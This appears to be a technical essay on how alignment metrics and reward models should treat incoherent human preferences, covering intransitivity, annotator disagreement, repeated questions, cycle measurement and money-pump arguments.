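# How alignment metrics should treat incoherent human preferences

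## Preference data, reward models and the three kinds of incoherence

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act in line with human intentions, preferences and norms. An alignment metric measures how far a system has achieved this. It is a score built from a set of test cases, a human target for each case, and a rule that compares the system's output with the target. The target is the human judgment, or set of judgments, that the system is expected to match.

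Human preferences are incoherent when no single consistent ranking can reproduce them. This happens for some requests because people disagree with each other, because one person answers differently from week to week, or because a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The system then has no single right answer to match. Metric designers often leave these cases out, but they may also be the hard ones, in which case the score would cover only the easier requests.

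### From comparisons to scores

Most human judgments of a language model's output are comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that applies voting theory to alignment, justifies this method on the grounds that people are much better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at specifying it.

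*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a dataset from the chip company Nvidia, illustrates the procedure. More than 6,400 annotators provided over 40,000 comparisons. Three to five people independently judged each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and justified their rating in a sentence or two. The scale has no zero, so an annotator who finds the two responses equally good still has to favor one. If neither response is valid, the annotator can choose a separate option.

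Preference labels are less reliable than the answer key to a mathematics test. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that annotators work under instructions and time pressure, and may reward a confident response that is wrong.

Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which is a model that gives each response a numerical score. They then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one response wins depends only on the difference between two scores. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of responses A and B to the same prompt, then

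$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where $A \succ B$ means that an annotator prefers A to B. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and the probability that an annotator picks A is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picks A and 1.31 if the annotator picks B, so a run of annotators picking B would push the two scores together and eventually reverse their order.

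The model can therefore accommodate disagreement about a single pair. If 73 of 100 annotators pick A, a score difference of about 1 fits the data almost perfectly. But the same difference fits two different populations. In one, every annotator leans towards A but picks B 27 percent of the time. In the other, 73 people firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B. According to Halpern and colleagues, standard practice is to assume the first case and treat conflicting labels as noisy observations of a truth that everyone shares.

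A reward model that gives each response a single score cannot represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, because the scores always imply a consistent ranking. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists transitivity as one of the two main assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model, along with the assumption that only score differences matter, and adds that real preferences violate both. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about circular preferences and replaces the single score with a richer representation of each response.

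There is an exact test. The log odds of a comparison are the logarithm of the probability that A wins divided by the probability that it loses, and under Bradley-Terry they equal $r(A) - r(B)$. Going round a loop of three responses, the differences cancel:

$$[r(A) - r(B)] + [r(B) - r(C)] + [r(C) - r(A)] = 0$$

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that scores can reproduce a set of comparisons exactly if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop. If they don't, training still produces scores, but those scores cannot reproduce all of the comparisons exactly.

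### What each part of a metric assumes

Comparisons also serve as test cases. The evaluator sets some aside, runs the system on them, and counts how often it picks the response that people picked. Each of the metric's three parts (cases, target and comparison rule) involves a decision about how to treat incoherence, even if no one noticed making it.

A widely used type of test for reward models involves all three decisions. One example, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts, most of them with one right response and three wrong ones, and a reward model earns credit when it scores the right one highest. In choosing the cases, the researchers kept the safety questions conservative wherever users might disagree about what a model should do. For the target, they relied on checks of correctness, arguing that human pairwise preferences bring in subjectivity. Their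 comparison rule is plain accuracy, which makes sense only if one response should score highest.

RewardBench 2 makes an exception to plain accuracy for prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which have several equally good answers. On these prompts, a reward model has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers has to exceed the spread among the correct ones. Under plain accuracy, a model could lose points for preferring green to red.

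When the target comes from human preferences, how the labels are processed matters a good deal. Wang and colleagues discard any pair that even one annotator marked as having no valid response. From the remaining judgments, they keep the three that agree most closely. They then apply an agreement filter, which drops the pair if those three still differ by more than a set amount, here two points. Otherwise, they round the average of the three to the nearest whole number.

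Some invented ratings show what this does:

| Ratings | Three that agree most | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 2: the second response is better |
| −1, 1, 1 | −1, 1, 1 | 0: a tie |
| −2, 1, 2 | −2, 1, 2 | pair dropped |

Two of the five people in the first row preferred the other response, but the final label does not record their disagreement. In the second row, a two-to-one split becomes a tie, although nobody reported one. Wang and colleagues publish such zero-rated pairs but leave them out when they train reward models. These choices may be quite sensible for training a general-purpose reward model, but they mean that much of the treatment of incoherence has happened before anyone computes an alignment score.

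### Intransitive, contradictory and contested judgments

Incoherent preferences come in three kinds, and they differ in whose judgments conflict and how.

Intransitive preferences form a circle: A over B, B over C, and C over A. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable, so when two candidates' scores differ by three points or less, the employer hires the more experienced one. Suppose Ana has a score of 120 and six years of experience, Ben has 122 and four years, and Carla has 124 and two years. The employer picks Ana over Ben and Ben over Carla on experience, but picks Carla over Ana on intelligence because their scores differ by four points. The employer's preferences are therefore intransitive, even though each choice follows a reasonable rule.

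A person makes contradictory judgments when they give opposite answers to the same question at different times or under different wordings. For example, someone may prefer the shorter of two drafts of a condolence note on Monday and the longer one on Friday. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked some 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six of the comparisons twice in every session, over three to five sessions, and shuffled the layout so that participants would not recognise the repeats. On average, participants changed their answer 6 to 20 percent of the time.

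In a contested case, different people hold opposed judgments, though each person may be consistent. For example, a user writes that their dog has died and asks what to do next. One annotator prefers the response that opens with sympathy, another prefers the one that goes straight to the practical steps, and both would answer the same way next month.

The first two kinds are easy to confuse, because a person who wavers at random will sometimes produce a circle by accident. Tversky separated them by having people make the same choice repeatedly and saying that a person prefers A to B if they choose A more than half the time. A circle in preferences defined this way is more than random wavering. In one experiment, eight students selected for early signs of circularity chose between pairs of gambles, and each student saw every pair twenty times over five weeks. Six had circular preferences. One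 of the six explained afterwards that he took the higher payoff when two gambles were close and the better odds when they were far apart, a rule that can produce a circle. When asked whether this rule might make his preferences circular, he said he thought not but was not sure.

### Ties, missing preferences and slips

Three other things can look like incoherence in a dataset but aren't: ties, preferences the person hasn't formed yet, and pairs of options the person can't weigh against each other. A tie is a judgment that two responses are equally good, which philosophers call indifference, and a consistent ranking can include ties. In the other two cases, the person has made no judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates the last case with the choice between losing the pyramids of Giza and losing the giant panda. Missing judgments make a ranking incomplete,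 but the judgments it does contain can still be consistent.

Annotation forms that don't allow ties can make indifference look like incoherence. Suppose an annotator finds three responses equally good but must pick a winner in each of the three pairs. If they choose at random, there are eight possible sets of answers and two of them are cycles, so a quarter of such annotators would appear to have intransitive preferences. Two indifferent annotators judging a single pair would disagree half the time, which would make the pair look contested.

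Careless errors are another kind of incoherence. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) classifies labels as errors if annotators assigned them for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness, a misread instruction or an interface fault. It reserves "human label variation" for disagreement that reflects real ambiguity or a real difference in outlook. A misclick and a sincere minority opinion look the same in the data, so separating them requires more information from the annotators. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, annotators explained their labels and later checked them again.

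### Three consistent people and a circle

A group's preferences can also form a circle when no individual's do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) traces the standard example to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. It needs only three people and three options. Person 1 ranks the options ABC, person 2 BCA, and person 3 CAB.

| | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
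| Person 1 (ABC) | A | B | A |
| Person 2 (BCA) | B | B | C |
| Person 3 (CAB) | A | C | C |
| Majority | A, two to one | B, two to one | C, two to one |

Three people can each have consistent preferences while a majority of them prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle. Whichever option one picks as the best, two of the three people prefer the same alternative to it.

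The result also does not depend on having exactly three people. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) treats the three rankings as types of annotator judging AI responses, and the circle appears whenever each type makes up less than half the population. If the types are equally common, each majority wins with probability 2/3. The log odds are then about 0.69 for each step and add up to about 2.08 around the loop, whereas Bradley-Terry scores would require them to add up to zero.

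A table of majority labels looks the same whether it came from three consistent people who disagree with each other or from three people who all have intransitive preferences, like Tversky's employer. Someone checking a metric therefore needs the individual answers to distinguish contested cases from intransitive preferences.

### Drop, average, preserve or flag

A metric's designer has four treatments to choose from, and the Condorcet cycle shows how far apart they are.

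The designer can drop the case. A filter that requires unanimity removes all three comparisons, so the prompt no longer affects the score. A looser filter that allows a two-to-one split keeps all three, so the circle remains.

Averaging, which here means any reduction of many judgments to one label or ranking, keeps the prompt but changes the target. If the majority labels for A, B and C form a cycle, no consistent system can match them all, since any ranking agrees with at most two of the three. Averaging each option's position instead records the disagreement as a three-way tie.

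To preserve the case, the designer replaces the single correct label with a distributional target, which records the share of people who gave each judgment. The target for the first comparison becomes "two thirds prefer A", and a system that predicts near-unanimous support for A loses points.

The choice of how to handle disagreement among annotators has measurable effects, at least in training. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compares five methods when training a model to be less toxic. The toxicity score fell by 0.242 with every rating kept, 0.229 with averaging, 0.158 with majority vote, 0.146 with one rating picked at random, and only 0.039 with full consensus required.

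The fourth treatment is to keep the case, flag it as contested, and score how the system handles it. The system might earn credit for setting out the options or asking the user what matters to them, and lose credit for picking a side as though the question were settled. This also requires judgments about what good handling looks like, and people may disagree about those too.

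## Finding out what kind of incoherence the data contain

The right treatment depends on the kind of incoherence. Recording a 60–40 split as a difference of opinion makes sense if two groups of people hold opposed views, but not if the annotators were clicking at random. Many preference datasets pool comparisons without recording who made each one, so nobody can tell from the data which kind of incoherence they contain.

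### What pooled comparisons leave out

Suppose a dataset holds thousands of anonymous pairwise comparisons of responses A, B and C. Two thirds of the answers favor A over B, two thirds favor B over C, and two thirds favor C over A. At least three kinds of population could have produced these answers.

Three kinds of population can each produce data in which two thirds of people prefer response A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. In a population of fixed groups, a third of people always rank the responses ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, which creates a Condorcet cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives a similar example. In a population of circular individuals, the same two thirds of people hold all three preferences, and the other third hold the opposite three. In a population of daily changers, each person picks one of the rankings ABC, BCA and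 CAB at random every morning and keeps it until evening.

| Population | Pooled share on each pair | Same person, same question, another day | One person's three answers in one sitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups | 2/3 | Always the same answer | Always consistent |
| Circular individuals | 2/3 | Always the same answer | Always a circle |
| Daily changers | 2/3 | Same answer 5/9 of the time | Always consistent |

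The populations have identical pooled shares and differ only in the last two columns, both of which are needed to tell them apart. Over many days, a daily changer picks A over B two thirds of the time. Under Tversky's rule, a person prefers whatever they choose more than half the time, so the daily changer would be classed as intransitive even though their ranking was consistent at every moment.

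Statistical modelling can recover some of the consistent rankings behind incoherent data, but not who holds them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) describes a model that treats each comparison as coming from one of several consistent rankings. The model was fitted to human answers from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a runaway car should spare. About 59 percent of comparisons followed a ranking that protects children and pregnant women, 26 percent followed one that protects doctors and executives, and 15 percent followed a third. Because these are shares of comparisons, the 26 percent could come from a quarter of the participants using that ranking every time, or from all of them using it a quarter of the time.

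An evaluator can collect the missing information in four steps, listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive: keep annotator identities, ask the same person some questions twice, collect all three pairwise comparisons among three responses, and ask annotators for their reasons.

### Keep annotator identities

An anonymous code for each annotator is enough to show whether opposed answers came from different people and whether the same people consistently favor the same side. An annotator who nearly always picks the shorter response probably prefers short responses, whereas mistakes would sometimes favor the longer one.

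Until recently, outsiders could rarely see how different annotators had answered the same pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverging Preferences* that public preference datasets had either one annotator per pair or a single label combining several annotators' answers. They released the individual annotations behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The standard release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement, so anyone measuring disagreement on that release would have underestimated it.

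MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators judged each pair and said whether the better response was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators gave each response a score from 1 to 5. The researchers inferred HelpSteer2 preferences from these scores, counting a one-point gap as a slight preference and any larger gap as a significant one. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them reported only ties or slight preferences. By this measure, 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge.

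A stricter definition gives much lower rates. In Zhang and colleagues' held-out test sets, annotators significantly preferred opposite responses on 74 of 500 MultiPref pairs (15 percent) and 69 of 576 HelpSteer2 pairs (12 percent).

To find the causes, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then independently labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well (kappa was just under 0.6, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

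| Class | Cause of divergence | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
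| Errors | Hallucinations and other faults in a response | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to 161 and 162 percent because the categories overlap. If one response is longer than the other and also uses headings, the pair counts under both verbosity and format. Adding the four style rows would therefore overstate the share of disagreements that involve style. Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as verbosity, complexity and differing readings of an underspecified prompt influence more than 75 percent of the disagreements.

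One of the underspecified prompts asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One response describes itself as a robust database, and the other prints a command prompt and waits. Both are reasonable readings of the prompt, so an annotator who prefers either one has not made a mistake. A reward model trained in the usual way still tends to favor one response about as strongly on such pairs as on pairs where annotators agree.

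The last row of the table counts responses with faults that some annotators missed or thought unimportant, so it doesn't measure how many annotators were careless. The percentages come from small samples. With 100 pairs, a true rate of 20 percent could easily show up as 13 or 27. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the texts, so a label of "verbosity" means they thought length had divided the annotators.

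### Noise and signal

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) separates noise, which is disagreement from slips and unclear instructions, from signal, which is disagreement from annotators' own beliefs and experience. This is much the same as the distinction between errors and human label variation.

How much signal to expect in annotators' disagreement depends on what they are judging. When they count how often the name "Susan" appears in a document, any disagreement is noise. When they say what an ambiguous image shows, clear guidelines help, but some reasonable disagreement remains. When they say whether a sentence is sexist, Kraus and Kroll expect varied answers and recommend keeping the variation. Comparisons of AI responses often mix all of these. If one response invents a date and the other rambles, annotators may disagree because some missed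 the invented date or because some hate rambling, and we can't tell which from the type of task.

Practice rounds, short sessions and a pilot study can remove much of the noise in advance. But raising agreement does not necessarily remove noise. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a research team that wrote detailed rules for classifying violence on television and achieved high agreement, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

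### Repeat some questions

Separate labels don't show whether an annotator in the minority held a firm view or was wavering, because each annotator in these datasets judged each pair only once. Asking the same annotators to judge the same pairs again would test this directly.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, work out what the repeats measure. Suppose an annotator pays attention to a share $\eta$ of the items and tosses a coin on the rest. Even on an item they attend to, there is a probability $\delta$ that their second answer is no better than a fresh coin toss. Then

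$$P(\text{same answer twice}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

Repeating questions cannot by itself separate carelessness from honest wavering. An annotator who attends to everything but wavers on a fifth of the items ($\eta = 1$, $\delta = 0.2$) gives the same answer to a repeated question 90 percent of the time. So does one who never wavers but clicks at random on a fifth of the items ($\eta = 0.8$, $\delta = 0$). Liu and colleagues mainly want to measure effort, and they assume that $\delta$ is small, which may not be true for close calls. Adding a few questions with obvious answers helps, since a careless annotator will get some of them wrong and an attentive one who wavers on close calls should not.

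The common alternative is to compare annotators with an expert, but then people with minority tastes look like bad annotators. Repeats compare people only with themselves, so legitimate differences between people don't affect the result. Comparison with an expert is also slow when most pairs are close calls. Liu and colleagues calculate that on three of the four preference datasets they examined, telling careful annotators from careless ones would take roughly 100 to 500 checked answers per person, even under optimistic assumptions.

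### A change of mind or noise?

In the kidney-allocation study by Keswani and colleagues, the repeated questions varied in difficulty. In the two easiest, one feature favored one patient and seven favored the other. In the two hardest, four features favored each patient. Participants' answers were noticeably more consistent on the easiest questions. They also changed their answers more often when the participants' own estimated priorities favored the two patients almost equally. Random clicking would have produced about the same number of reversals on every question, so it cannot explain all of them.

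Some of the reversals may have been changes of mind. To look for these, the researchers fitted a separate model of each person's priorities in each session and checked how far one session's model agreed with the next. They then split the 404 participants at the median on both measures:

- 147 had relatively steady answers and steady priorities.
- 55 had steady priorities but unsteady answers, which looks like wavering.
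- 49 had steady answers but shifting priorities.
- 153 were unsteady on both.

Because of the median split, these numbers cannot show how common instability is, only how the two forms of it go together.

People with steady answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have been working out what mattered to them. An evaluator would want to ignore the change if it came from fatigue and follow it if people were working out what mattered, but Keswani and colleagues conclude that the reason can't be identified from choices alone.

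Timing provides some evidence of whether people are wavering or changing their minds. For the group that was unsteady on both measures, models trained on one session usually predicted later answers worse as more time passed. Wavering around fixed priorities would make predictions equally poor at every interval, so the growing error suggests that the priorities changed. An evaluator can apply the same logic by repeating questions within a session and again some days later. If 10 percent of answers flip within an hour and 10 percent flip after two weeks, people are probably wavering, but if the two-week figure is 25 percent, some of them have probably changed their minds. The kidney study covered at most two weeks and asked laypeople about hypothetical patients, so it provides little evidence about slower changes or about doctors.

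### Collect complete triples

To detect intransitive preferences, one person has to compare A with B, B with C, and A with C. Repeating a comparison cannot detect them, because someone with circular preferences can give the same answer every time.

Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes such triples as a consistency test in their own right. They fit into a single session and don't require the annotator to repeat old questions. Their weakness is that an annotator answering at random would still be consistent on 75 percent of triples without ties, and on 48 percent (13 of the 27 possible sets of answers) with them. If chance is scaled to 0 and perfection to 1, an annotator who is consistent on 90 percent of triples scores 0.6 without ties and 0.81 with them. Amidei considers the test unsuitable for annotation without ties.

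Ties can also be intransitive. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) examines pooled judgments of search results. When the crowd judged A tied with B and B tied with C, it judged A tied with C only 32 percent of the time. Differences too small to notice individually can add up to a noticeable one. An evaluator should therefore count intransitive ties separately from preference cycles.

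A circle may also appear because the annotator changed criterion. In Amidei's example, an annotator compares two of the pairs on grammar and the last one on fluency. The three judgments form a circle even though each is sound. Amidei therefore recommends the test for narrow criteria and warns against it for general ones such as overall quality. Comparisons of AI responses usually ask which response is better overall, so a circle there may show only that the annotator judged different pairs by different criteria.

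### Ask for reasons

The most direct way to detect a change of criterion is to record people's reasons for their choices, as HelpSteer3-Preference already does. If someone prefers A to B and B to C for being "more accurate", but C to A for being "shorter", the change of criterion explains the circle.

People do not always know why they chose as they did, and behaviour can supplement what they report. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 preference items so that annotators had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Three people judged each item and picked a reason from a short list. Annotators who went back and forth between the two responses, which the researchers take as a sign of indecision, were more likely to disagree with the others. Those who reread some part of the item were more likely to agree.

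The study also found that annotators often decided before reaching the end, and skipped more of the response they rejected (about 22 words on average) than of the one they chose (about 16). But skimming does not seem to explain the disagreement, because annotators who disagreed had read about as much of the text as those who agreed. They also read at similar speeds, taking 338 milliseconds per word when they disagreed and 315 when they agreed. Reading behaviour may help an evaluator decide which cases to ask about again, but it is too weak a signal to classify a single judgment.

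### Measuring the circular part

Once an evaluator has triples, they can measure how circular the comparisons are. Counting majority cycles misses much of this circularity, because comparisons can have a strong circular tendency even when the majority order is consistent. The Hodge decomposition splits a set of comparisons into a part that scores can reproduce and a part that is purely circular. Singh and Davidov (2024) base a statistical model on this split in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*.

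The calculation starts from margins, where the margin of A over B is the share of people who prefer A minus the share who prefer B. A 70–30 split gives a margin of 0.4. Suppose the margins are 0.4 for A over B, 0.3 for B over C, and −0.1 for C over A. For three responses, the circular part is the sum of the margins around the loop divided by three, which here is (0.4 + 0.3 − 0.1)/3 = 0.2 for each pair. Subtracting this from each margin leaves the consistent part.

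| Comparison | Margin | Consistent part | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B over C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C over A | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Sum of squares | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The consistent parts add up to zero around the loop, so scores can reproduce them. The squares of the two parts add up to the total, so the circular share is 0.12/0.26, or about 46 percent. Yet majorities prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, which is a consistent order. As Singh and Davidov point out, preferences can have a circular component and still be transitive. The majority preferences here would form a circle only if the circular part exceeded 0.3.

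The method extends to more responses. If every pair has the same number of answers, each response's score is the sum of its margins over the others, divided by the number of responses. Subtracting the difference between two responses' scores from the margin between them leaves the circular part. To test the Bradley-Terry model specifically, the evaluator should use log odds instead of margins, because under that model the log odds around a loop sum to zero. In this example the circular share would be 47 percent, almost the same as with margins.

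Small samples produce circular parts by chance. With 100 independent answers per pair, the 0.2 in the example has a standard error of about 0.06, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 20 answers the standard error is about 0.12, and with the three to five annotators that preference datasets typically use, the figure for a single prompt is almost uninformative. The decomposition also does not identify the kind of incoherence. The fixed groups, the circular individuals and the daily changers all produce pooled margins of 1/3 on every edge and a circular share of 100 percent.

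### How often judgments run in circles

There seems to be no published figure for how often people's judgments of AI responses form cycles, and most of the large datasets could not provide one. MultiPref has two responses per prompt, and a cycle needs three. HelpSteer2 annotators scored each response separately, and preferences derived from one person's scores are always transitive.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembles 1.3 million human preferences between answers to long-form questions, but it tests only language models for cycles, not the human preferences. Most of those preferences come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where one comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later and still has a higher score. Preferences defined this way cannot form a cycle, because the preferred comment always has the higher score.

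The nearest human figure comes from the crowdsourcing study of search results, where 96 percent of triples without ties were transitive and about 4 percent were circular. But the judgments concern only search results for twelve queries, and they pool several people's answers. Pooling can hide circular preferences that individuals have and, as Condorcet's example shows, create circles that no individual has. Tversky's experiment can't be used to estimate a rate either, because he selected students who had shown signs of circularity.

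Researchers sometimes build cyclic datasets on purpose, and these are easy to mistake for human data. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes four, made by changing the rating criterion from one pair to the next, so that, for example, honesty decides one comparison and helpfulness another. Bradley-Terry reward models predicted 50 to 63 percent of these preferences correctly, and a model that can represent cycles predicted all of them. This result demonstrates what the richer model can represent, but it is not evidence that people's preferences form such cycles.

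The other kind consists of cycles in the judgments of language models, which often stand in for human annotators. Jahan and colleagues measured three such judges, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) covers two more.

| Judge | Material | Triples in a circle |
|---|---|---|
| People, pooled | Search results | about 4% |
| GPT-4o | Long-form answers | 4.7% |
| Llama 4 | Long-form answers | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Long-form answers | 15.3% |
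| Llama 3 8B | AI responses | 10.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | AI responses | 7.6% |

These rates are not strictly comparable. Jahan and colleagues call a triple untestable if one answer wins both comparisons, since the third comparison then cannot complete a circle. Random answers without ties would form circles in 25 percent of all triples, but in 50 percent of those where the first two choices form a chain. A rate is therefore hard to interpret unless its publisher states which triples it covers. For the two Llama 3 models, the rates fell to 8.5 and 6.0 percent when the judgment concerned only how well the response followed instructions, which fits Amidei's warning about general criteria.

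Newer models show cycles as well. Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models to make repeated comparisons and found more intransitivity than any single ranking with random noise could produce, even with the wording and order of the options held fixed. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. This happened on factual questions too. Some of one model's inferred rankings placed Denver third by population among 50 American cities, and another placed it 41st. Population is a factual matter, so a stable pattern in the disagreement doesn't make it a legitimate difference of outlook.

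None of these rates can substitute for a human rate, but measuring the human rate would not take a large study. If about 5 percent of triples form circles, about 460 independent triples would be enough to estimate the rate to within two percentage points. That is fewer than 1,400 comparisons, and HelpSteer3-Preference has more than 40,000. Each annotator would have to judge all three pairs in a triple, with ties allowed, and repeat some of the judgments a week later.

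## Deciding whether the incoherence is an error to correct

An evaluator can find conflicts in someone's judgments by repeating questions or by collecting all three pairwise comparisons among three options, but still has to decide whether a conflict is an error. Few people would object to correcting data that misrecord what the person thinks, such as a misclick. The decision is harder when the data accurately record circular, wavering or divided judgments. Philosophers and economists have long argued about whether such judgments are themselves mistakes.

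### The money pump

The best-known argument against circular preferences is that other people can exploit anyone who has them. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a dean who has offered someone a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A), with an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C) as alternatives. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only a little money, but prefers C to A because C pays a lot more. The candidate therefore pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now has the original contract, is $60 poorer, and would pay to swap A for C again.

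A candidate who knows all the offers in advance can avoid this. They can predict that after accepting B in the second swap, they would pay to swap it for A, leaving them with A and less money. They prefer C to that, so they stop after the first swap.

Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The dean announces all three at the start, and the candidate can accept only one:

1. Pay $20 to keep contract A.
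2. If the candidate refuses, swap A for B.
3. If the candidate refuses again, swap A for C.

At the third offer, the candidate would take C, which they prefer to A. Refusing the second offer therefore leads to C, and they prefer B to C, so they would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to B, and they prefer A to B even after paying $20, so they accept the first offer. Because they looked ahead, they pay $20 for a contract they already had.

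The conclusion that circular preferences are irrational needs six premises, which in plain words are:

- Rational people predict their own later choices and take them into account, at least if they have chosen rationally so far.
- It is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free.
- Anyone who prefers X to Y would also prefer a very slightly worse version of X to Y.
- Whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the person can still reach.
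- Someone could face this series of offers.
- If preferences would force a person to act irrationally in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

A common objection to the fourth premise is that the candidate could decide at the start to refuse to pay, and stick to that decision. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, discusses a rule that would have this effect. An option is "covered" if another option beats it and also beats every option it beats, and the rule is never to end a series of choices with a covered option. In the example, A minus $20 beats only B. A beats both B and A minus $20, so A covers A minus $20. Nothing covers A, B or C. The candidate may therefore end up with any of the three contracts, but may not pay $20 to end up with A.

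Following this rule sometimes means choosing against a preference. A candidate who expects to accept B has to refuse the first offer, even though they would rather pay $20 and keep A. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because a person's preferences should already include everything they care about when they choose. Thoma thinks it is no worse than choosing from all three contracts at once with circular preferences, since whatever the person picks, they prefer something else. They disagree about whether rationality applies to single choices or to whole series of them. The money pump cannot settle this, because its fourth premise already assumes an answer.

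Even if the argument succeeds, an evaluator can't use it to decide which ranking should be the corrected target. It shows that the three preferences cannot all be rational, but reversing any one of them produces a consistent ranking (ABC, BCA or CAB). An algorithm that repairs the cycle therefore needs another criterion for choosing among these rankings.

Some circular preferences also turn out to be consistent when the options are described more fully. In another of Gustafsson's examples, someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because staying at home would then be cowardly. Staying at home out of cowardice is a different outcome from staying at home without it, so the preferences are consistent. Gustafsson allows such distinctions only if it is rational to care about the difference, since otherwise redescribing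 the options could excuse any pattern of choices. Comparisons of AI responses may contain similar cases, because a refusal can seem sensible when the alternative is a dangerous answer but preachy when the alternative is a careful one.

### When neither option is better

The case for correction is weaker when people cannot rank two options. Their preferences violate completeness, which requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Completeness is separate from transitivity, which requires that a person who finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, also finds X at least as good as Z.

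*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may be unable to say that either is better, because they have no common scale for freedom and security. This differs from a tie, because an extra $100 on one side would settle a choice between exactly equal options but probably wouldn't settle this one.

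Incomparable options can make a consistent person look incoherent. Suppose an annotator cannot rank a warm reply against a practical one. Adding a useful phone number improves the practical reply, but not by enough for the annotator to rank the two. If the form records "can't say" as a tie, the warm reply is recorded as equal to both versions of the practical reply, even though the version with the phone number is recorded as better than the one without. No single ranking fits these three records. Some intransitive ties in preference data may arise this way.

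A money pump against incomplete preferences is harder to build. Someone who cannot rank A against B might swap A for B and then B for a slightly worse version of A, but their preferences don't require either swap. Gustafsson constructs a more elaborate series of offers that does force a loss, using extra premises, including that the rationality of a choice cannot depend on what the person actually does later.

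Drawing on work by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can protect themselves by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down. After trading A for B, they refuse the worse version of A and keep B. They don't have to act against a preference to do this, unlike the candidate with circular preferences. Gustafsson accepts that difference but sees nothing irrational in abandoning such a plan later. Even if that is right, people who stick to the plan avoid the loss.

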